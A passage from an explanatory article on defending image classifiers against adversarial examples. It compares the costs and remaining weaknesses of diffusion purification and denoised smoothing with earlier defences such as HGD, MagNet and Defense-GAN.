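| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
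| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 100,000 takes 1,000 times as much computation but multiplies the radius by only about 2.5. If each copy needed a full run of NADD at 1.08 seconds, 10,000 copies would take three hours on one GPU. Denoising in one step is much faster, but the system still has to run the denoiser and the classifier thousands of times per image.

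Kassis and colleagues did not attack certified defences, but they consider the computation prohibitive and note that changes beyond the certified radius may still be invisible to people. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against changes within that radius. The system may also withstand many larger changes, but the certificate does not protect against an attacker who finds one that causes an error.

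### Which earlier weaknesses remain

Unlike HGD, diffusion purification and denoised smoothing do not depend on chosen attacks, because their denoisers can learn from clean images and random noise. Diffusion models also cover varied data far better than Defense-GAN's generator did. DiffPure kept 89% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 44% for Defense-GAN.

| Earlier weakness | Diffusion purification | Denoised smoothing |
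|---|---|---|
| An attacker can follow gradients through HGD and MagNet | Remains, though gradients take more memory and computation | Remains, but can't change the answer within the certified radius |
| Defense-GAN's long search hid errors from standard attacks | Remained until researchers used better gradients | Removed within the radius, because the proof does not depend on an attack |
| The classifier makes mistakes on cleaned images | Remains | Remains, but the proof accounts for it through a smaller radius |
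| Defense-GAN needs a slow search for each image | Remains in most versions; NADD takes about a second | Remains, because certification needs thousands of noisy copies |
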